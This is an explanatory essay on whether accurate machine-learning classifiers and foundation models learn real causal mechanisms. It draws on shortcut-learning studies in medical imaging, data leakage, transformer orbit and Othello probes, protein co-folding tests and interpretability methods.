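The theorem concerns agents, which make decisions to achieve an objective. A classifier is an agent in this sense because it chooses labels to minimise a loss. An agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls below the best score possible with the same information. A local intervention changes one variable regardless of the values of the others, for example by setting it to a fixed value or adding a fixed amount.

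Suppose an agent has zero regret after every local intervention on the variables that affect its score, and after every random mixture of these interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, somebody who sees only the agent's decisions can then reconstruct which of those variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the regret is not zero but is at most a small amount δ, the reconstruction has errors at most proportional to δ and may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after all these interventions.

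The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether people are ill without seeing their protein levels. A correct "ill" earns three points and a correct "healthy" earns two, so "ill" is the better guess whenever more than 40% of people are ill. Researchers set the protein high in a share p of people and low in the rest. If the protein causes the disease, the share who are ill is

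0.1 + 0.8p,

and the best guess switches from "healthy" to "ill" when p passes 37.5%. If the protein has no effect, half of the people are ill whatever p is, and the best guess is always "ill". An agent that guesses well for every p therefore reveals whether the protein matters. Richens and Everitt's method repeats this with many mixtures of interventions, and they tested it on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

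The theorem demands a lot of the agent, which must do well after changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. The proof also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment and that the best decision isn't the same in every environment. However, the agent is told which change has occurred, so it doesn't have to cope with surprises. Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks without first observing how they fare, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

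A single held-out score falls far short of these requirements, because it covers one environment with no intervention. In the protein example, the rule "ill if the level is high" has zero regret in that environment whichever process produced the data, so its success there can't identify the process. Tests at ten hospitals would still cover very few of the environments in the theorem. Richens and Everitt do expect an agent robust to a smaller set of changes to reveal some of the causal structure.

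"Learning a causal model" also has a technical meaning in the theorem. The agent's decisions across all the environments contain the same information as the model, but the agent need not store that information in a readable form. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract a causal model from any sufficiently robust controller, and so gain the understanding they lacked when they built it. This idea is attractive for systems such as AlphaFold, which Richens and Everitt mention as an example of accurate prediction without better understanding, but somebody would first have to show that the system is robust enough.

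### Pneumonia models that identified the hospital

In diagnosis, the most useful features are often effects of the disease. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look white on an x-ray, and a classifier that responds to the whiteness should work wherever pneumonia has that effect. But a confounder, such as the hospital, can influence both the image and the label. Traces of the hospital in the image can then become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but fails when data is collected under different conditions.

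A popular story illustrates shortcuts, though the writer Gwern Branwen traced many differing versions and found no good evidence that it happened. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, but the network learns to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without.

Hospitals provide much better evidence. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest x-rays from three American sources. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's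 labels also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained a network on x-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new patients.

| Test x-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the combined set than on either part of it. In the combined set, a patient with pneumonia probably came from Mount Sinai and a patient without it probably came from the NIH, so recognising the source helps greatly in ranking patients from different hospitals, though it doesn't help within one hospital. A method that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

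The network detected pneumonia about as well on the Indiana x-rays as it had within Mount Sinai, so the figure of 0.931 had overstated its ability from the start. The Indiana figure is uncertain, because only 39 of the x-rays there showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an x-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right made this easier, but the network didn't depend on them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Another network made no mistakes in telling which of two Mount Sinai departments an x-ray came from. The researchers realised only afterwards that the departments used machines from different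 manufacturers.

To test whether the network used this information, they built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

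This is stronger evidence than a fall in performance alone, because the researchers controlled the relationship between hospital and disease. When they strengthened it, the network scored better on the usual test but appeared to get worse at the task itself.

### COVID-19 models trained on separate sources

In 2020, several research teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest x-rays with high accuracy. Many of the teams had taken all their COVID-19 x-rays from one source and all their other x-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the labels perfectly.

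*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach. The positive examples were 408 images from scientific publications and websites, and the negative examples came from 112,120 x-rays taken at the NIH. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on x-rays from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish x-rays also did badly on the original set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

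DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity probably wasn't responsible. The labels might also have differed in meaning, because published figures tend to show obvious cases, whereas many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible on their x-rays. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish x-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

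They then edited images to see which features affected the network's prediction. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative x-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of an x-ray, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

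The network may still have used some real signs of COVID-19. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another system to make negative images look positive, it changed the markers but also changed the lungs in ways that radiologists would expect. They concluded, however, that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found both kinds in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes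 these tests may still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for.

### Beer, beans and knee x-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose a task for which knee x-rays should have been useless. They trained networks on x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of joint disease, to predict which people avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUROCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

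Hill and colleagues linked the predictions about eating beans to other information in the knee x-rays, including where the images came from and who the patients were. Beans themselves are not thought to affect the knee. Diet varies with sex, region and background, so an x-ray that reveals any of these also gives information about diet. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of an x-ray.

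*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper, argues that the task should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding. That seems too strong. A person who knew where each patient lived and what people there usually drank could also do better than chance, and would understand why. It would still be a mistake to treat the result as a discovery about knees.

The example is a useful warning because the conclusion is obviously absurd. If the same networks had predicted something plausible, such as future heart disease, with an AUROC of 0.73, many readers would have assumed that the knee contained an early sign of it.

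### Two machines of the same model

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hospitals could avoid these problems by buying identical equipment. The study used photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue produces as it absorbs the light. It included calf images of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 people with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. All the images came from two machines of the same model.

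The machines each had small faults, such as broken sensors and characteristic patterns of noise. The researchers corrected for these as well as they could, but a network could still identify which machine had produced an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. A patch 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, gave an AUROC of 0.98 if it included all the wavelengths. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

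Bender and colleagues then trained diagnostic networks on groups of patients in which machine and disease were correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with a coefficient, φ, that runs from −1 to 1. With equal numbers of ill and healthy people, a φ of 0.5 means that 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy were scanned on the same machine.

A network trained on data with a moderate correlation between illness and machine (a φ of −0.5) did well on test groups where the correlation was the same or stronger. Its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. A network trained without any correlation did about equally well on every test group. At the extremes, where every ill person had been on one machine and every healthy person on the other, the networks' answers depended entirely on the machine.

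Some bias was already evident at a φ of 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 62.5% and 37.5%. A small study could easily have such an imbalance by chance. The same group had earlier found a similar problem with patients' sex (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*), but the machine left a much clearer trace in the images than sex did.

The two machines were different versions of the same model, which may account for some of the difference between them. Balancing the training data by machine worked, but the researchers had to leave out patients and know that the machine was the variable to balance.

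### Data leakage

A classifier can also get an inflated score because of a mistake in the test. In data leakage, the model's training data or inputs include information it wouldn't have in real use. The model may then fail on new data, even from the same hospital.

Leakage often happens when a dataset contains several examples from the same person. The NIH collection has 112,120 x-rays from only 30,805 patients. If a developer divided the images at random, many patients would appear in both the training set and the test set, and a network could score well by recognising individuals whose diagnoses it had already learned. Zech and colleagues prevented this in the NIH and Mount Sinai data by putting all of each patient's x-rays in the same set. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches*, a 2026 review of 37 studies, treats it as a warning sign if a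 reader can't confirm that a study separated people this way.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), surveyed reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They divide the errors into three broad groups. Some studies fail to keep training and test data separate. Others give the model an input it shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure medicine in a study that aims to predict high blood pressure. In the rest, the test cases don't represent the population the study makes claims about.

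Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. Several had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. The errors included filling gaps in the data with estimates calculated from the training and test cases together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

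Leakage is easier to fix than a shortcut because a careful reader can often find it in the code without knowing anything about the phenomenon. A better split of the same data won't remove a shortcut. In the pneumonia study, the researchers separated the patients properly, and the network still scored 0.931.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar signals

In these medical examples, the researchers suspected a specific shortcut, such as a hospital, a marker or a machine. A classifier that relies on a feature nobody recognises is much harder to judge. The feature may be an accident of how people collected the data, or it may be real and people have never learned to see it.

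Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images can contain useful patterns that people don't notice. Researchers already knew that changes almost invisible to a person could make a network misclassify a photograph, and many regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the changes instead add patterns that really are associated with the wrong class.

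The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, changed the pixels very slightly until a network assigned the photograph to that class, and made that class the new label. To a person, the result looked like a badly mislabelled dataset, with dogs marked "ship" and trucks marked "cat".

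They then trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible objects in the training photographs had no relationship to their labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the same classes.

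Not all such changes contain useful patterns. In a published response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that made one network misclassify images but didn't help a new network trained on them to classify ordinary photographs. The original experiment still shows that a feature can be invisible to people and predictive on held-out images. But its training and test photographs came from the same collection, so it doesn't show that the feature would work on photographs collected in another way.

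People can't dismiss a feature as a shortcut just because they don't recognise it. The signals networks use to predict race from x-rays, or sex from retinal photographs, could include both artefacts of data collection and real differences in anatomy.

External validation, or testing a model on data from other places, can answer part of the question. If a model works at many hospitals with different machines, procedures and patients, it probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to the original hospital. If its performance drops, some relevant condition has changed, but researchers can't tell which one from the drop alone. The new hospital may label cases differently or treat milder illness, so DeGrave and colleagues checked the labels before they blamed shortcuts.

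A good result on an external test is also ambiguous, because some shortcuts work at both the original and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the x-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that detects sex will gain accuracy in both. Some of the performance the models kept on the external test may therefore have come from shortcuts too.

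Chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), are another example. A drain on an x-ray is a strong sign that the patient has the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a network which learned to detect drains could miss patients in an emergency department who haven't had one inserted yet. Those are the patients who most need a diagnosis. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that their network had an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A test at another hospital wouldn't reveal the problem if doctors there had also treated most of the patients before the x-ray.

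External validation by itself cannot identify a cause either. If a gene produces both the protein and the disease, and is equally common everywhere, a classifier based on the protein will be 90% accurate in every hospital, even though lowering the protein won't cure anybody.

To tell whether a feature is a shortcut, researchers need cases in which it varies separately from the disease. They can edit images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, or balance the training data, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospitals. Both methods require somebody to name the feature first. If nobody knows which feature it is, researchers have to test candidates one at a time, and a signal that remains after every test may still come from something they haven't thought of.

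## Tests of whether an accurate model has learned the mechanism

In the medical examples, nobody could list all the features a model ought to use. Testing is easier when scientists already know the mechanism, because they can work out how a model that had learned it would behave in unusual conditions.

Most models in these tests predict a sequence or a structure instead of sorting inputs into a few classes. The results still matter for classifiers, because both kinds of model are trained in the same way, on their outputs alone. The main model in this section is itself a classifier with thousands of classes, since it predicts a planet's position by choosing one of 7,000 bins for each coordinate.

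### A transformer trained on orbits

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict positions, as Kepler did, would learn anything like Newton's law.

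They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

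### The inductive bias probe

The state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. According to Newton's laws, the planet's future depends only on its current state, so two histories that end in the same state have the same future. If a model has learned this, it should also treat such histories alike when it learns a new task that depends on the state.

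Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it an inductive bias probe. (It isn't a probe in the usual sense of a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity.) For the orbits, it works as follows:

1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state. The researchers used random linear formulas.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 examples of this task, then record its predictions for other histories.
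3. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original model each time.
4. For each pair of histories, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The similarity of two histories x₁ and x₂ is

I(x₁, x₂) = −E[(m(x₁) − m(x₂))²],

where m is the copy trained on one task and E is the average over all the tasks. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two histories alike. The probe doesn't count predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave many rules possible. It measures which kind of rule the model tends to settle on.

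The transformer's similarities didn't match the oracle's, so it had not worked from the Newtonian state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. The result was almost the same for simpler systems of two bodies with comparable masses.

### Predicting the force of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict gravity directly. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points for the eight planets of our solar system, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. An oracle that used the forces from the two most similar known states did well.

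In a larger test, they trained the transformer on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It goes back to programs such as BACON, which, as King describes, looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Here the program could combine the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. The correct answer was Newton's law:

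F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The researchers ran the search on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they used the oracle's predictions instead, the search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and a search that must return a formula will return a fairly arbitrary one if no short formula fits. The result is good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that the network applies several different laws.

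The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses, which the transformer had to infer from positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the path reveals very little about that mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces within each orbit to remove the effect of mass, and the transformer still did badly.

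### Building in some of Newton's laws

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), by Lemos and colleagues, is the study Beisbart discusses in which a network did recover the law of gravity. They used 30 years of data on the paths of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons.

The researchers built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other). They also assumed that the force law is the same everywhere and in every direction. They didn't supply the masses or the formula for the force. Symbolic regression on the forces the network had learned produced Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also estimated the masses accurately.

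This network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. The transformer had no built-in concept of force, and nothing in its training rewarded learning one.

### Kepler's and Newton's methods in transformers

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer had failed. One problem was that each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random list of numbers, so the network initially had no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these numbers had an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network can't calculate gravity reliably if its distances are this inaccurate.

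They trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors. They then used linear probes to test which quantities were present in the networks' internal activity. The results depended on how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
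|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws suggest why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a · Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with two positions can make a good prediction by working out a. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

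The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because noise has less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points. A developer who chose the most accurate network would therefore have rejected the one that represented the force best. The ellipse describes the orbit correctly, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the star suddenly lost half its mass.

These results show that a transformer can represent gravity, but they don't overturn the original finding. Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes, not the inductive bias probe. All their simulated stars also had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

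Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used a test closer to the original. They trained transformers to predict orbits, fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit, and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. A cosine of 1 means the two forces point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The plain transformer averaged 0.337. A version with positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how each body's representation changes over time averaged 0.544, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees. The researchers trained each design only once for this comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A different design predicted positions best.

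A model that captures a regularity without its cause can still help a scientist. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated orbits. Its internal frequencies closely followed Kepler's third law, f ∝ a^(−3/2), where f is how often a planet orbits its star and a is the size of the orbit. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the star is (2πf)²a, so a physicist could deduce from this law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But the physicist would have to make that deduction, and the researchers had to know which quantities to compare.

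### The Othello dispute

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's discs. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. For a transformer trained on random legal games, the best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

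Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the network's internal activity to change the contents of a square. The network's predicted moves then mostly fitted the edited board, which is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board to choose moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes were enough if they classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

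Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with the inductive bias probe. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 examples. They repeated this for 100 different sets of labels. One score measured whether the copies gave the same answer when different sequences of moves led to the same board, and another measured whether they gave different answers for different boards. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

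The transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score.

The researchers suspected that the networks mainly encode which moves are legal, rather than the full board. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The transformer was also worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63).

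The two kinds of test can disagree because an ordinary probe tests what information is present in a network, while the inductive bias probe tests what the network relies on when it learns something new. The same internal activity might encode both the board position and the order of the moves. With only 100 examples, a network could easily base its answers on the order.

Random labels are also an unusual task, because even a player who could see the whole board would have to memorise the label for each position. Knowledge of the game clearly helped when Vafa and colleagues used a more natural task, deciding which colour had more discs. The transformer trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Overall, the evidence suggests that these networks contain a lot of information about the board but don't always use it as the basis for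 learning new tasks.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs jointly predict the shape of a protein and the position of the smaller molecule that binds to it, called the ligand. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested four of these programs with changes whose effects chemists can predict.

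One test of programs that predict protein structures used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of CDK2 attract ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups. The researchers replaced the amino acids that interact with ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so can't hold ATP in the same way. They repeated the test with another protein, MEK1, because its structure was not in any of the programs' training data. They also tried other changes, including some that blocked the binding pocket entirely. A University of Basel summary of the study reports that in more than half of the cases, the programs predicted the same structure as for the unaltered protein.

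These programs always place the ligand somewhere, so a placement doesn't necessarily mean that the ligand would bind. But a program that had learned the physics should at least have moved the ligand out of a blocked pocket.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found a similar problem with the shapes of proteins. In tests on 200 proteins, AlphaFold 3 predicted the same shapes after they deleted 10% of the amino acids or changed up to 40%, even when they chose the changes to make the protein unstable. An unchanged prediction is sometimes correct, because many natural proteins have similar shapes despite large differences in sequence. The most convincing cases are those in which AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original shape for proteins that experiments had shown to switch to another shape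 after such mutations.

### Centaur and human behaviour

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or the structure of a task.

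Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Bowers and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people typically remember about seven. They also got it to give a reaction time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person.

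Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for several tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur should then have stopped predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, but it still predicted them better than the original Llama model did. This suggests that it had learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task.

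Part of the disagreement is about what models like Centaur are for. If Centaur predicts people's choices much better than a psychological theory does, the theory is probably missing something. Binz and colleagues used such gaps in prediction to improve a simple model of how people choose between products. This can work even if Centaur's mechanism doesn't resemble a person's. But the resemblance is necessary if psychologists want to use Centaur itself to explain memory, because such an explanation should account for people's limits as well as their successes.

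### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. Biologists hoped to use them to learn which genes control which others. A common approach is to measure the strength of the model's attention between each pair of genes. High attention might mean that one gene regulates the other, or only that the two tend to be active together, perhaps because a third gene controls both.

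Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared attention with the results of interventions. In the main dataset, experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in human leukaemia cells and measured which other genes changed. Attention in Geneformer predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 for a simple correlation between the genes. The normal variation in each gene's activity, which contains no information about pairs of genes, predicted them better, with an AUROC of 0.881.

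Combining three simple statistics about each gene gave a score of 0.895, and adding attention did not improve it. In another cell type, attention predicted the changes better than correlation did, but it still added almost nothing to the simple statistics.

Kendiukhov also switched off parts of the network's attention. Removing the 50 of 324 parts that best matched a database of known regulatory relationships made no significant difference to the predictions, while removing 20 at random made them slightly but significantly worse. If the predictions had depended on those 50 parts as a circuit for gene regulation, removing them should have done more harm.

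The attention patterns did carry some information, and in the later layers they matched the database of known relationships with an AUROC of up to about 0.75. The tests covered only some parts of the network, so knowledge of gene regulation might be stored elsewhere. However, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the broader internal activity of both models and also found mostly groups of genes that are active together or belong to the same pathway.

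### What a failure or a pass can establish

Failing a test is evidence that a model has not learned the mechanism only if a model that had learned it would have passed. In the orbit experiment, the oracle showed that a model with the right information could pass. Kendiukhov had no comparable check, because no known method reliably recovers gene regulation on this scale. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the test itself could be partly responsible for the negative results.

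Even a clear failure applies only to the model tested and the way it was used. The orbit result doesn't show that transformers can't represent forces, and Liu and colleagues later trained some that did. The model's original predictions are still as accurate as they were, but a failure means people have no good reason to trust it when conditions change and only the mechanism would predict the effect, such as when a mutation blocks a binding site.

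In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue from the orbit and single-cell studies that interpretability research studies the model, not the world, and that models often fail to learn real mechanisms. They argue that developers have to encourage a model to learn mechanisms during training, because nobody can later extract an explanation that the model doesn't contain. The orbit studies support this, since changes to the training made a large difference, but they don't show that every model trained only to predict will lack the mechanism.

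Passing a test rules out the alternative mechanisms that would have failed it, but others may remain. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an example. Suppose an object moves in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1. The force holding it there could weaken with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grow in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. Both laws give an acceleration of 1 at this radius, so they produce the same motion, and no amount of data about this orbit could distinguish them.

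If the object is instead released from rest at a radius of 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. A model that passes every test on the circular orbit could therefore be badly wrong about the release. Passing both tests would rule out one of these laws, but not a third that agrees with the correct one at both distances and differs elsewhere.

A model can predict accurately without learning the mechanism even when researchers build the right type of equation into it. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, study networks that learn how cells or animals spread and multiply. The equation has separate terms for random spreading, movement in a direction and growth, and the network learns the form of each. They warn that several combinations of terms can produce almost the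 same data, and that small changes in training can alter the learned terms while leaving the predictions nearly unchanged.

The inductive bias probe also requires researchers to specify a candidate mechanism in advance. They could do this for planets and Othello because they already knew the rules.

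## Turning an accurate model into a testable hypothesis

When nobody knows the mechanism, researchers can't check a model against it, but they can still search an accurate model for hypotheses about it. A network that predicts sex from retinal photographs must be detecting some difference between photographs of men and women, and studying the network may help researchers find that difference.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the network recognises men by their longer retinal blood vessels. This suspicion combines three claims:

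- Researchers can read the feature from the model. In this case, they could work out the length of a person's vessels from the network's internal activity.
- The model relies on the feature. The network's prediction would change if the vessels were longer or shorter.
- The feature belongs to the world mechanism. Men really do have longer vessels, as a result of biological differences between the sexes.

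Each claim needs its own evidence. A network may carry information about vessel length that has no effect on its answer. Or it may rely on vessel length for a reason unrelated to biology. For example, if a clinic photographed men with a wider-angle camera, more of each vessel would fit in the picture. Men's vessels could also really be longer even though the network uses a different feature.

### Tools for studying a trained model

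Probes, like those that read the Othello board from a transformer, can test the first claim. Let h be the list of numbers that make up a network's internal activity for one photograph. If a simple formula, often a weighted sum of the numbers in h, predicts vessel length in new photographs, people can read vessel length from the network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses human vision to illustrate why a network may not use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

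A researcher has to think of a feature before looking for it with a probe. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each a is that feature's strength for one input. Most strengths are zero. People try to name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. Posner and colleagues report that this method found features in ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, that match binding sites and other structures biologists already knew. But a sparse autoencoder divides up a network's activity in only one of many possible ways. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features differed between autoencoders, although the features as a whole covered much the same part of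 the activity.

Attribution estimates how much a model relies on each feature. If s is the model's score for "male", a common estimate is

contribution = a × ∂s/∂a,

which is the feature's strength multiplied by how fast the score rises with it. A feature with a strength of 2 and a slope of 0.3 has an estimated contribution of 0.6. This assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero. Suppose a model answers "male" if either of two features is present. When both are present, a small change in either makes no difference, so both have an estimated contribution of zero, although the answer depends on nothing else.

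Researchers can also remove a feature and run the model again, which is more direct. In the same example, however, removing either feature alone would leave the answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, where later parts of the network partly compensated for one that researchers had removed.

A large effect can also mislead. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so the disrupted song doesn't show what the region itself does.

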